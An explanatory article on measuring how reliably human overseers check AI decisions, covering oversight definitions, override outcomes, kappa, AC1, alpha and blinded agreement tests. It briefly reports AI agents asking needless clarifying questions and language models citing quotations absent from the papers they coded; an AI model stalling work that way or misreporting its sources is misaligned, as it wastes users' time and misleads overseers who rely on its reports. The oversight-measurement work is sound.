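# Measuring the reliability of human overseers of AI

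## What does it mean for a human overseer of AI to be reliable?

Human oversight of AI means giving people the job of checking an AI system's decisions or actions, and the power to change or stop them, so that they can step in when the system goes wrong. These people are called overseers or reviewers. They check AI systems used for credit approvals, benefit claims, medical scans and job applications, and more recently AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own. Some laws require human oversight, including the European Union's AI Act for high-risk systems.

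In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that hardly anyone asks whether proper oversight of a given agent is possible at all. This is a position paper, so it offers arguments rather than measurements. Still, anyone who claims that a human check makes an AI system safer ought to be able to show that the human catches problems, and to do that they first have to define "reliable".

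### A working definition of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

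"Deliberate" in that definition means that an organisation has given particular people the job, trained them for it and made a place for it in its structure. A colleague who happens to notice an odd output is not an overseer. Gaube and colleagues use "intervene" broadly, to include correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, passing it up the hierarchy, and retraining or redesigning the system. A narrower sense is more practical for measuring individual reviewers. An intervention, or override, is then any act by which an overseer changes, blocks or reverses what the AI system decided or was about to do.

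The framework around the definition has two layers, a task layer and an oversight layer. One of the worked examples involves a tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The task layer contains the tool, the radiologists who use it and the hospital's protocols. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the tool's performance over time. Overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then monitor again, because the intervention has changed the situation. Some check single outputs in real time, some look for patterns that only show up over days or weeks, and others check whether the organisation complies with its regulations and contracts. One person can hold several of these roles.

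The real-time reviewer understandably gets most of the attention, since they can still act before the output takes effect. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, treats this stage as potentially the most consequential for that reason. But a person who sees one case at a time is badly placed to notice that a system treats a whole group unfairly, because that takes aggregate data.

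Gaube and colleagues set three standards of effectiveness, each more demanding than the last:

- **Handover.** The human takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For this the human needs to know what is going on at that moment. It also helps if the system gives a signal, which it may not. The EDPS recalls a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky.
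- **Error detection.** The system keeps running and producing output, and the human has to pick out what is wrong with it and decide whether to override. Success depends on whether the errors are detectable at all, whether this person can detect them, and whether the available interventions work.
- **Synergy.** The human and the AI system together do better than either would alone. The reviewer now has to leave the good outputs alone as well as stop the bad ones.

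An overseer can meet the standard of error detection and still fail at synergy, by catching many errors but also changing many correct decisions to wrong ones. Whether people can reach synergy dependably is an open question. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the research as mixed: operators have caught machine errors in some settings, but critics see no good evidence that human and machine together reliably do better than either alone.

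### Consistent, accurate, effective

People use "reliable" interchangeably for three qualities in a reviewer. The first is consistency, meaning that another reviewer, or the same one a week later, would reach the same verdict on the same case. The second is accuracy, meaning that the verdict is right. The third is effectiveness, meaning that the reviewer's presence reduces harm. *Human gold standards are built, not given*, an opinion piece in Hindustan Times, explains that measurement scientists reserve "reliability" for consistency and use "validity" for measuring the correct thing.

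The same article gives an example that helps distinguish them. A public-service chatbot correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are right, while another fails it because a citizen who follows the advice will miss the deadline.

In variations of this example, oversight can be consistent, accurate or helpful without being the other two. Suppose five reviewers share a checklist whose only question is whether the eligibility rules are correct. All five pass the answer and would pass it again next week, so they are consistent but wrong, and the citizen loses out. Suppose instead that there is no checklist and only one of the five fails the answer, but she reads the log a month later, after the deadline. Her verdict is accurate, but it differs from everyone else's and comes too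 late to help. Finally, suppose a reviewer wrongly passes the answer while half his colleagues would have failed it, but he routinely attaches the official leaflet to every reply. The leaflet gives the deadline, so the citizen applies in time, and the oversight has helped despite the wrong verdict and the disagreement among reviewers.

Over many cases, the three are not completely independent. When two reviewers give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20 cases out of 100, they make at least 20 mistakes in 200 answers, so their average accuracy can't exceed 90%. Disagreement therefore limits how accurate the pair can be, but agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, as the example of the five reviewers with the bad checklist shows.

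Whether an overseer's accurate verdict has any effect usually depends on their power to act on it. Sterz and colleagues give four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes being able to stay attentive through a dull shift), and fitting intentions. Without causal power, the other three are not enough. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS that group could not alter how the regulator applied the algorithm, so its members could have judged every grade correctly without any grade being changed.

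A fourth thing organisations like to record is whether reviewers followed the procedure. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of the 2025 seminar that produced the framework, lists this as a possible metric, along with the detection and overriding of errors and long-term outcomes. It is probably the easiest of these to record, but the reviewers with the one-line checklist would get a perfect score on it.

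### The four results of a review

Not much can happen to a yes-or-no decision under review. The AI system was right or wrong, and the reviewer changes the decision or leaves it. So there are four possible results:

- the reviewer catches an error;
- the reviewer misses an error;
- the reviewer leaves a right decision alone;
- the reviewer wrongly changes a right decision.

Psychologists analyse such results with signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to overseers.

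Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it deserves, is a common explanation for why reviewers miss errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a preprint about pathologists' work with AI, credits the concept to the psychologists Mosier and Skitka. Experts show this bias too. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy dropped significantly, whatever their experience. Effort and attitude also seem to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants working on an annotation task were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably.

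A missed error does not prove automation bias, because the reviewer may have checked carefully but lacked the knowledge to catch it. *Stuck on Suggestions* uses a stricter measure from an earlier review by Goddard and colleagues, which counts only cases in which a person first judged correctly, then switched to a wrong answer after seeing the system's output. This separates automation bias from lack of knowledge much better, but it requires every reviewer to commit to an answer before seeing the system's, which is easy in a laboratory but inconvenient in a busy office.

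In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a plain-language article on the psychology of oversight, notes that overseers sometimes introduce errors into outputs that were accurate or fair. This fault gets less attention than failing to correct bad outputs. Sterz and colleagues attribute it to too little trust in the system or too much confidence in oneself. Just telling reviewers to be more suspicious could therefore lead them to miss fewer errors but introduce more.

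### Where the right answer comes from

Sorting reviews into those four results requires knowing which AI decisions were wrong. Evaluators score both the AI system and the overseer against a reference answer, which is a verdict or a later outcome. Reference answers come from four main sources, all of which can fail.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains why later outcomes, such as whether a borrower repays or a patient turns out to be ill, are a less dependable check on a reviewer's decisions than they seem. The available records often contain a stand-in for what the reviewer is trying to judge, such as the cost of a patient's care instead of medical need, or re-arrest instead of reoffending. A reviewer who is good at judging need can then score badly against cost. Records also show only the outcome of the action taken. If a bank refuses an applicant, nobody finds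 out whether the applicant would have repaid the loan, so wrong refusals go undetected. The decision can also change the outcome. If a reviewer spots that a patient is in danger and gets her treated, and she stays well, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

An expert panel is quicker, but the experts' disagreements affect the reference answers. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI classifier. They scored the same judgements against two sets of reference answers. Against the labels in the public image collection, AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then regraded the images and judged 23 of the 50 too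 doubtful to count as either healthy or diseased. On the other 27, AI help raised accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%, and the gain was no longer significant in the main analysis.

Whether the AI helped depends on which answer key is used, and the new key is not obviously better. Baltay and colleagues acknowledge that before the panel members discussed the images, their agreement was only 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The study is also small, and its reviewers were teenagers with no medical training, so the shift would probably be a different size in a hospital.

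Sometimes there may be no single right answer. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of disagreement among clinicians. If they disagree about whether a medical note kept an emergency instruction, someone has made a mistake, and discussion can settle it. But they may all have defensible reasons for disagreeing about whether the note is complete enough, and forcing a single verdict discards that information.

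A planted case is a decision that the organisation has deliberately made wrong and put into the queue to see whether the reviewer stops it. Planted errors may not resemble real ones, so a reviewer may be good at spotting the errors that a colleague invents and hopeless at spotting those that the system makes. A hand-picked mix of errors can mislead in the same way. Baltay and colleagues picked their images so that the classifier made exactly eight misses and seven false alarms by the original labels, and they warn that this is not its natural pattern of error. Planted cases also test only the queue they go into. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a preprint on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. Even reviewers who catch every planted error can't stop wrong decisions that are never sent to them.

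The remaining option is the written rule, under which a decision is wrong if it breaks the policy. But two people can read the same policy and disagree about whether a decision breaks it. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators judged 120 episodes from tau2-bench, a test of AI agents in customer-service tasks. Both had read the same policy document, but they found it comparatively hard to agree on whether the agent had complied. They had to meet to decide what compliance meant, then judge that question again. They settled on whether the final state obeyed the policy, regardless of missteps the agent had corrected along the way. A clear rule can also leave out something important, as the checklist did by not including a deadline.

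### Two reviewers and 1,000 decisions

The measures of a reviewer are easier to compare using an invented caseload, in which an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. The base rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the AI system is wrong, is therefore 5%. In this example the reference answers are beyond dispute, which is seldom true in practice. Because there are only two possible answers, reversing a wrong decision always corrects it, and reversing a right one always introduces an error.

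Two reviewers each check the same 1,000 decisions, 50 of which are wrong. Reviewer A catches 35 of the errors and wrongly reverses 38 of the 950 correct decisions. Reviewer B catches 45 errors and wrongly reverses 190 correct decisions.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 35 | 45 |
| Errors missed | 15 | 5 |
| Right decisions left alone | 912 | 760 |
| Right decisions wrongly changed | 38 | 190 |
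| All decisions changed | 73 | 235 |
| Override rate | 7.3% | 23.5% |

The override rate is the share of all reviewed AI decisions that the overseer changes, whether rightly or wrongly. Reviewer A changed 73 of 1,000 decisions (35 + 38), and Reviewer B changed 235 (45 + 190). An office can fill in only the bottom two rows without reference answers.

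## How is agreement between reviewers measured?

An office without reference answers can still check whether its reviewers are consistent by giving two of them the same decisions and comparing their verdicts. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases on which both give the same verdict. It is easy to explain but usually overstates consistency, because two people who rarely object to anything will agree most of the time, even if they object to different cases.

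Suppose a new pair, Reviewers C and D, check the same 1,000 AI decisions. Each flags 50 decisions as wrong, including 20 that both flag.

| | D flags | D does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C flags | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| C does not flag | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

C and D agree on 940 decisions (20 + 920), or 94%. If each had picked 50 decisions at random without reading them, on average 2.5 decisions would be on both lists and 902.5 on neither, so they would agree on 905, or 90.5%. Their actual agreement is only 3.5 percentage points higher.

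### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes out the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For C and D the calculation goes like this:

1. Observed agreement is 940 / 1,000 = 0.94.
2. Each reviewer flags 5% of the decisions and leaves 95% alone. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the cases and both would leave 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 alone. Expected agreement is the sum, 0.905.
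3. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.035 / 0.095, or about 0.37.

C and D could have agreed at most 9.5 percentage points more often than chance, and they agreed 3.5 points more often. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when reviewers agree less often than they would by chance.

Suppose the same pair reviews a second caseload of 1,000 decisions, and each flags 500. They both flag 470, both leave another 470 unflagged, and disagree on the remaining 60. Raw agreement is again 94%, but expected agreement is now only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is 0.44 / 0.5 = 0.88.

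### The prevalence paradox

The two caseloads have the same number of disagreements, yet kappa is 0.88 in one and 0.37 in the other. This is the prevalence paradox, in which kappa can be low despite high raw agreement because one verdict is much more common than the other. Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) described it in *High agreement but low Kappa*, along with a second paradox, that kappa can rise when reviewers flag at different rates. Suppose C flags 80 decisions and D flags only 20, all of them among C's 80. They still disagree on 60 cases, but kappa rises slightly, from 0.37 to 0.38.

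For someone running an oversight team, the low kappa in the first caseload is probably right. C and D each flag 50 cases in the first caseload and have 20 in common, while in the second they each flag 500 and have 470 in common. If a wrongly refused loan gets a second look only when the reviewer on duty flags it, then in the first caseload an applicant's chance of a second look depends heavily on who is on duty. The 94% agreement figure doesn't show this.

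The paradox can mislead people who compare kappas from different caseloads. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of the AI system's errors and wrongly flag 10% of its right decisions, and they make their mistakes independently. If the AI system is wrong half the time, their kappa is 0.64. If it is wrong 5% of the time, their kappa is 0.25, even though the reviewers are just as accurate and their raw agreement is 82% in both cases. So a company that improves its AI system can expect kappa among its reviewers to fall, and a manager who blames the fall on slacking would be wrong. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots similar curves for several levels of skill, and in all of them kappa falls as one verdict becomes much more common than the other.

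Kappa also breaks down when a reviewer never flags anything, which can plausibly happen in oversight. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) had pairs of clinicians diagnose personality disorders in 67 patients. In one pair, who saw eight patients, one clinician diagnosed avoidant personality disorder in one patient and the other diagnosed it in none. They agreed on seven of the eight patients, but kappa was 0. This happens whenever only one reviewer gives the same verdict every time, because observed and expected agreement are then equal. If neither reviewer ever flags anything, kappa is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Wongpakaran and colleagues list such pairs with a kappa of 1, so two reviewers who approve everything could get a perfect score.

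### Two other ideas of chance

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) introduced a coefficient called AC1 to avoid these paradoxes. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but calculates expected agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two reviewers' flag rates. For C and D, q is 0.05, so expected agreement is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. AC1 is then (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.93.

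The gap between 0.37 and 0.93 comes entirely from how each formula estimates chance agreement. Cohen's formula calculates how often two unrelated sets of verdicts would match if they had the same flag rates as the reviewers' verdicts. Gwet's formula, as Wongpakaran and colleagues explain it, assumes that people give a random verdict only when they are unsure how to classify a case. If 900 of the decisions are plainly fine and both reviewers can see that, their agreement on those 900 is not due to chance, and there is no good reason to subtract it. Under Gwet's formula, chance agreement can never exceed 0.5, and it is small when nearly all the verdicts are alike.

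However, AC1 is a poor check on whether reviewers read the decisions, because it doesn't distinguish a reviewer who saw that 900 were fine from one who never opened them. If C and D pick their 50 flags at random, AC1 is still about 0.90, and if they share no flags, it is 0.89.

Wongpakaran and colleagues nonetheless conclude that AC1 is better than kappa. Across twelve diagnoses and four pairs of clinicians, kappa ranged from 0 to 1, while AC1 stayed between 0.75 and 1, close to raw agreement. But staying close to raw agreement is an advantage only if raw agreement is itself a sound measure. Gwet is also one of the paper's four authors.

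Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines Krippendorff's alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Expected disagreement is the chance that two verdicts drawn at random from both reviewers' pooled verdicts differ. C and D gave 2,000 verdicts in total, 100 of them flags, so the chance of drawing one flag and one non-flag is 2 × (100 × 1,900) / (2,000 × 1,999), or about 0.095. Their observed disagreement is 0.06, so alpha is 1 − 0.06 / 0.095, or about 0.37.

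Here alpha and kappa are almost identical because C and D flag at the same rate, but they diverge when the rates differ. In the example where C flags 80 and D flags 20, kappa rose, but alpha doesn't change, because the combined total is still 100 flags. Krippendorff's alpha in effect treats reviewers as interchangeable, so a difference in their flagging habits never raises the score. That suits an organisation in which any reviewer may get any case.

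| | C and D, few flags | C and D, many flags | 50 random flags each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

### More reviewers, graded verdicts and missing verdicts

Cohen's kappa fits two fixed people who both judge every case. Real review teams are seldom so tidy. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, gives rules for choosing a coefficient, which come down to the following:

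| Who reviews | Kind of verdict | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| The same two people, every case | Yes or no, or unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
| The same two people, every case | Graded | Weighted kappa, or alpha for ordered grades |
| Three or more, same number per case | Yes or no, or unordered categories | Fleiss' kappa |
| Three or more, same number per case | Graded | Alpha for ordered grades |
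| Some verdicts missing, or a varying number of reviewers per case | Any | Alpha |

Fleiss' kappa is based on agreement between pairs of reviewers. If three people review a decision and two of them flag it, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so that case scores one third. Observed agreement is the average score over all cases, and expected agreement is calculated from all the reviewers' pooled verdicts. The reviewers can change from case to case as long as their number stays the same. Cohen's kappa requires the same reviewers throughout, because it uses each reviewer's own flag rate.

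Alpha can also be calculated when some verdicts are missing. If a reviewer was ill on Tuesday, the calculation uses the remaining pairs of verdicts on Tuesday's cases and drops only the cases with a single verdict.

Suppose verdicts are graded, so that reviewers can accept a decision, ask for a small correction, ask for a large one or block it. A reviewer who accepts disagrees much less with one who asks for a small correction than with one who blocks, but plain kappa treats both disagreements as equally bad. Weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement according to its size. With linear weights, a disagreement of two steps gets twice the penalty of one step, and with quadratic weights it gets four times the penalty.

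The same ratings can give very different values of kappa depending on how disagreements are weighted. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI systems while they are in use, on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". A second rater, who had not seen these ratings, rated seven of the twenty. The two raters agreed exactly on five and were one step apart on the other two. From these seven pairs, Ansari calculates a kappa of 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights.

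Kappa can also be written as 1 minus the ratio of the observed penalty to the penalty expected by chance. When there are no weights, this gives the same result as the earlier formula.

| Weights | Penalty for one step / two steps | Observed penalty | Expected penalty | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 / 1 | 2 | 4.3 | 0.53 |
| Linear | 1 / 2 | 2 | 5.4 | 0.63 |
| Quadratic | 1 / 4 | 2 | 7.7 | 0.74 |

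In both real disagreements, the ratings were one step apart, so the observed penalty is 2 in every row. Only the penalty for the hypothetical random raters rises as the weights get steeper, because some of their ratings would be two steps apart.

Ansari committed to quadratic weights before anyone compared the ratings, reports the other two values, and warns that the weighted figure would have been 0.87 if the raters had agreed on one more item. But the abstract gives only the 0.74, and many readers see only the abstract. An author who picked the weights after seeing the results could choose among three values that suggest quite different levels of agreement.

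### "Moderate", "substantial" and other labels

Ansari calls the 0.74 "substantial" and the 0.53 "moderate", terms from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On that scale, a kappa below 0 is poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and above 0.80 almost perfect.

Different scales can give the same kappa different labels. C and D's 0.37 is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale but "poor" on Fleiss's, where the lowest band runs up to 0.40. Altman's scale has nearly the same cut-offs as Landis and Koch's but calls the top two bands "good" and "very good". *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics teaching text, prefers Altman's wording because Landis and Koch's "almost perfect" sounds too good to be true. It says that either scale is only a guide and doesn't help much in working out what an assessment means for patients.

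The prevalence paradox makes fixed bands even harder to defend. Agreement between the imaginary reviewers who each catch 90% of errors would be "substantial" with a bad AI system and "fair" with a good one. The bands also don't carry over to other coefficients. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable and that the Landis and Koch labels are inappropriate for AC1. Wongpakaran and colleagues had applied those labels to AC1, and agreement between one pair of clinicians moved from "moderate" to "substantial" only because the formula changed. With AC1 and the same labels, agreement between C and D would be "almost perfect", as would agreement between two people flagging at random.

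Caban calls it a category error to apply the Landis and Koch scale to AI judges and proposes minimum values of alpha instead: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 when a score decides whether a system goes into use. The 0.67 and 0.80 correspond to cut-offs that Krippendorff recommended for content analysis, the coding of texts. Higher minimums make sense when more is at stake, but these values are conventions too, and Caban admits that meeting them could become a formality.

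The advice is more useful on what to do when a team misses the threshold. Caban cites an experiment in which three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of AI responses to people with mental health problems. Their agreement was below chance level, with an alpha of −0.203. Caban thinks that "safe" was too poorly specified for anyone to measure reliably, and that lowering the threshold would have been the wrong response.

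### Intervals and sample size

A kappa calculated from 1,000 decisions estimates the kappa that the same two reviewers would get over a very large number of similar decisions. A 95% confidence interval shows how far off the estimate could plausibly be. The usual large-sample formula gives an interval of about 0.24 to 0.49 for C and D's kappa of 0.37, and about 0.85 to 0.91 for the second caseload, where kappa is 0.88.

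The number of decisions is 1,000 in both caseloads, so why is one interval four times as wide? When flags are rare, kappa depends mostly on a handful of cases, in this instance the 80 that at least one reviewer flagged. If C and D had reviewed only 100 decisions, with 5 flags each and 2 in common, kappa would still be 0.37, but the interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.77. That is compatible with flagging at random and also with quite good agreement. (With so few flags, even the interval is rough.)

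Wongpakaran and colleagues give a real example of this fragility. For one pair of clinicians who saw 19 patients, kappa was 0.64 for histrionic personality disorder and 0.44 for antisocial personality disorder. The difference came entirely from one extra patient on whom they disagreed.

Published tables help with choosing a sample size, but they depend on assumptions. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of how doctors read scans of hip and knee replacements, used such a table to choose 59 cases, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a kappa above 0.50 under the table's assumptions. In a queue where reviewers flag 5% of decisions, 59 cases would contain about three flags per reviewer. An office with such a queue should decide how many flags it needs, then calculate how many decisions would contain them. Halving the width of a confidence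 interval takes about four times as many decisions.

Filling the sample with suspicious cases instead would produce more flags, which would narrow the interval. But kappa depends on how common flags are, so a kappa from such a sample is a poor estimate of kappa in the ordinary queue.

The interval also accounts only for chance in which decisions were sampled, not in which two reviewers took part. If an office with 40 reviewers tests only C and D, it can't use the interval to estimate how well its other reviewers agree.

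### How often do researchers correct for chance?

Research on testing AI agents often doesn't report a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Caban examined 55 papers from 2022 to 2026, and 31 of them give no such measure, according to Caban's own table. Caban reports the number as 26, or 47%, which leaves out five papers that give only raw percentages. One of the five is the paper on InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, which reports that its contractors agreed 72–77% of the time when ranking outputs.

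Neither figure is an estimate for the whole field, because Caban picked the papers by hand to fill nine categories. Three of those categories were defined by whether their papers were likely to use agreement statistics well, badly or not at all. Five of the 55 papers involved no rating, so they had no agreement to report. Several others are well-known benchmarks, such as SWE-bench for software engineering, in which a fixed program decides whether the agent succeeded, so there is no agreement between raters to measure. It also matters whether the program's verdict is right, but kappa doesn't measure that.

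Caban coded all 55 papers alone, then had three language models from different companies code them independently, five times each. The four raters reached an alpha of 0.834 on which coefficient, if any, a paper reported, but only 0.549 on whether the paper had used its coefficient properly, which is below Caban's own minimum for exploratory work. The claim that about 80% of the sample misuse or omit these statistics depends on the second judgement, and the four raters' figures for it ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. The models also supported 8–10% of their codes with quotations that weren't in the papers. So the count of missing statistics is fairly reliable for these 55 papers, but the misuse rate is much less so. Most of the papers concern people or models scoring AI agents for research, so organisations that employ overseers may not have the same habits.

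### What to report

The full table of verdicts, like the one for C and D, is the most useful thing to publish because readers can use it to calculate a different coefficient if they prefer one. The table needs only four numbers for binary verdicts and more for graded ones.

Raw agreement should be reported alongside the chance-corrected coefficient because it is easy to understand. Most raw agreement is on the more common verdict, so it helps to report agreement on flagged and unflagged cases separately. Agreement on flagged cases is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags from both reviewers, which gives 2 × 20 / 100, or 40%. The same calculation for unflagged cases gives 2 × 920 / 1,900, or 97%. In the second caseload both figures are 94%, so reporting the two percentages makes the prevalence paradox easy to see.

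A study then reports one coefficient, with its name, its interval and, for graded verdicts, the weights. The coefficient and weights are chosen before anyone sees the results. Some medical researchers report several measures. *Degenerative findings in lumbar spine MRI*, in which three raters assessed scans of 59 people's lower backs, gives percent agreement, kappa and Gwet's coefficients, all with 95% intervals.

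The whole report for C and D fits in a few lines. They reviewed 1,000 decisions. Both flagged 20, each flagged 30 that the other did not, and neither flagged the remaining 920. Raw agreement was 94%, with 40% agreement on flagged cases and 97% on unflagged ones. Cohen's kappa was 0.37, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.49. A manager who finds kappa hard to picture can use the 40%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen flag from either reviewer was matched by the other.

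## How is a blinded agreement test run, and what can it not show?

In a blinded agreement test, reviewers judge the same cases without seeing each other's verdicts. A stricter form also hides the AI system's verdicts. Kappa means little if the reviewers could see each other's verdicts, since one might flag a decision only because the other already had. Kappa would then partly measure that reviewer's willingness to go along with the other.

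### Running the test

A review office can run the test in six steps:

1. Draw most of the cases at random from the ordinary queue. Add extra cases from categories that are rare but serious, such as decisions to stop someone's benefits.
2. Give every case to at least two reviewers, who judge it alone and don't discuss it until both verdicts are in.
3. Remove from the file the other reviewer's verdict, any earlier decision on the case and, for the stricter form, the AI system's verdict.
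4. Mix the test cases into the day's normal work, so that reviewers can't tell which ones they are.
5. Give some cases to the same reviewer again a few weeks later, with no sign that they are repeats.
6. Before anyone sees a verdict, write down how the office will analyse the results, including which coefficient it will use and what it will do about missing or mistaken entries.

The added serious cases should be reported separately. Suppose two reviewers agree on 570 of 600 randomly drawn cases (95%) but on only 42 of 60 serious ones (70%). Pooling the two groups gives 93%, which hides the much lower agreement on serious cases.

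Some organisations already do part of this. MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that funds start-ups with social aims, has two screeners judge each application independently. The two meet only if they disagree (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*). An organisation with a process like this already has most of the data for an agreement test, provided it keeps the verdicts from before the meeting.

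Staff should know that the office runs such tests, but not which cases are involved. The office also has to decide in advance which reviewer's verdict applies to the real applicant.

### What each kind of blinding rules out

| What the reviewer doesn't see | What this rules out |
|---|---|
| The other reviewer's verdict | Copying, or deferring to a senior colleague |
| An earlier human decision on the case | Reluctance to contradict the record |
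| The AI system's verdict | Agreement that exists only because both reviewers followed the AI |
| That the case is part of a test | Extra care that the reviewer wouldn't take on a normal day |
| That the case is a repeat | Giving the old answer from memory |
| Which version of the AI system was in use | Leniency towards the version that is supposed to be better |

Hiding the AI system's verdict changes the reviewer's task. A loan reviewer normally reads the AI's "refuse" and decides whether to let it stand, but in the strict test she decides from the application alone. Her verdicts then reflect her own judgement, whereas in the looser test they also reflect any influence the AI's verdict has on her. An office needs both tests to understand its everyday oversight.

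Blinding can also fail by accident. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) examines AI agents that ask needless questions. For example, an agent told to ship the draft addressed to Sam asks which draft the user means, even though only one is addressed to Sam. The study used a fixed rule to decide when a supervisor should step in, and two people checked the rule by judging samples of episodes. The first annotator, who was also the paper's first author, worked from files whose names ended in a code for the right answer. He reports that he didn't notice the codes, and his kappa with the rule was 0.933. The second annotator, whose files had meaningless names, reached a kappa of 0.900 on 60 episodes. The leak therefore probably made little difference here, but a similar one could invalidate another study's results.

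The second annotator then judged 60 shuffled episodes from before and after a fix to the agent, without knowing which were which. Kappa between the annotator's verdicts and the rule's was 0.791. In three episodes the annotator had pressed "n" but meant "y", and correcting these raised kappa to 0.921. These values are consistent with disagreements falling from five to two. On Landis and Koch's scale, the correction moved agreement from "substantial" to "almost perfect".

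Zavattari and his co-authors rightly report both values, because corrections of this kind can make a result look better than it is. If a team rechecks only the disagreements, every slip it corrects will raise agreement, while slips that happened to produce a match stay in the data. It is fairer to have annotators confirm all their verdicts before anyone compares them, or to recheck some of the matches as well.

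### Asking the same reviewer twice

Two reviewers may disagree because they hold different standards or because each is inconsistent. Only having them judge the same cases again can separate these explanations, but researchers seldom do this. *Consistency is Key* (2023), a paper on annotators who label text for language research, notes that researchers have long routinely reported agreement between annotators but rarely measure whether annotators agree with themselves. In its experiments on four language tasks, people gave answers that contradicted their earlier ones.

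Raters can rely less on memory when the gap between rounds is longer. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate seven research ideas in each of two rounds, a median of 23 days apart (*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*). Six of the ideas came from an AI system. The seventh, written by a person, was the same in both rounds, and nobody had told the participants that an idea would recur.

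On a scale from 0 to 10, the repeated idea scored 0.44 points higher on average in the second round, which could easily be chance, but individual scores changed much more. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when everyone repeats their score exactly and near 0 when the two scores are unrelated, was 0.586, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.76. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a researcher's score would have to move by about 4.4 points, nearly half the scale, before anyone could confidently call it a change of mind rather than noise.

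Judging an early research idea is unusually vague work, and each person repeated the judgment for only one idea, so a benefits office shouldn't expect the same figure. The analysis plan also matters, because whether the average shift was statistically significant depended on how the authors treated outliers.

Repeated cases also help to separate a change in the reviewers from a change in the AI system. If reviewers approve more of its decisions in June than in January, either it has improved or they have become more lenient. Zhang and colleagues tuned their AI system to the first round of ratings, and its ideas seemed to do better in the second round. The gain disappeared once the researchers allowed for the change in scores on the idea repeated in both rounds.

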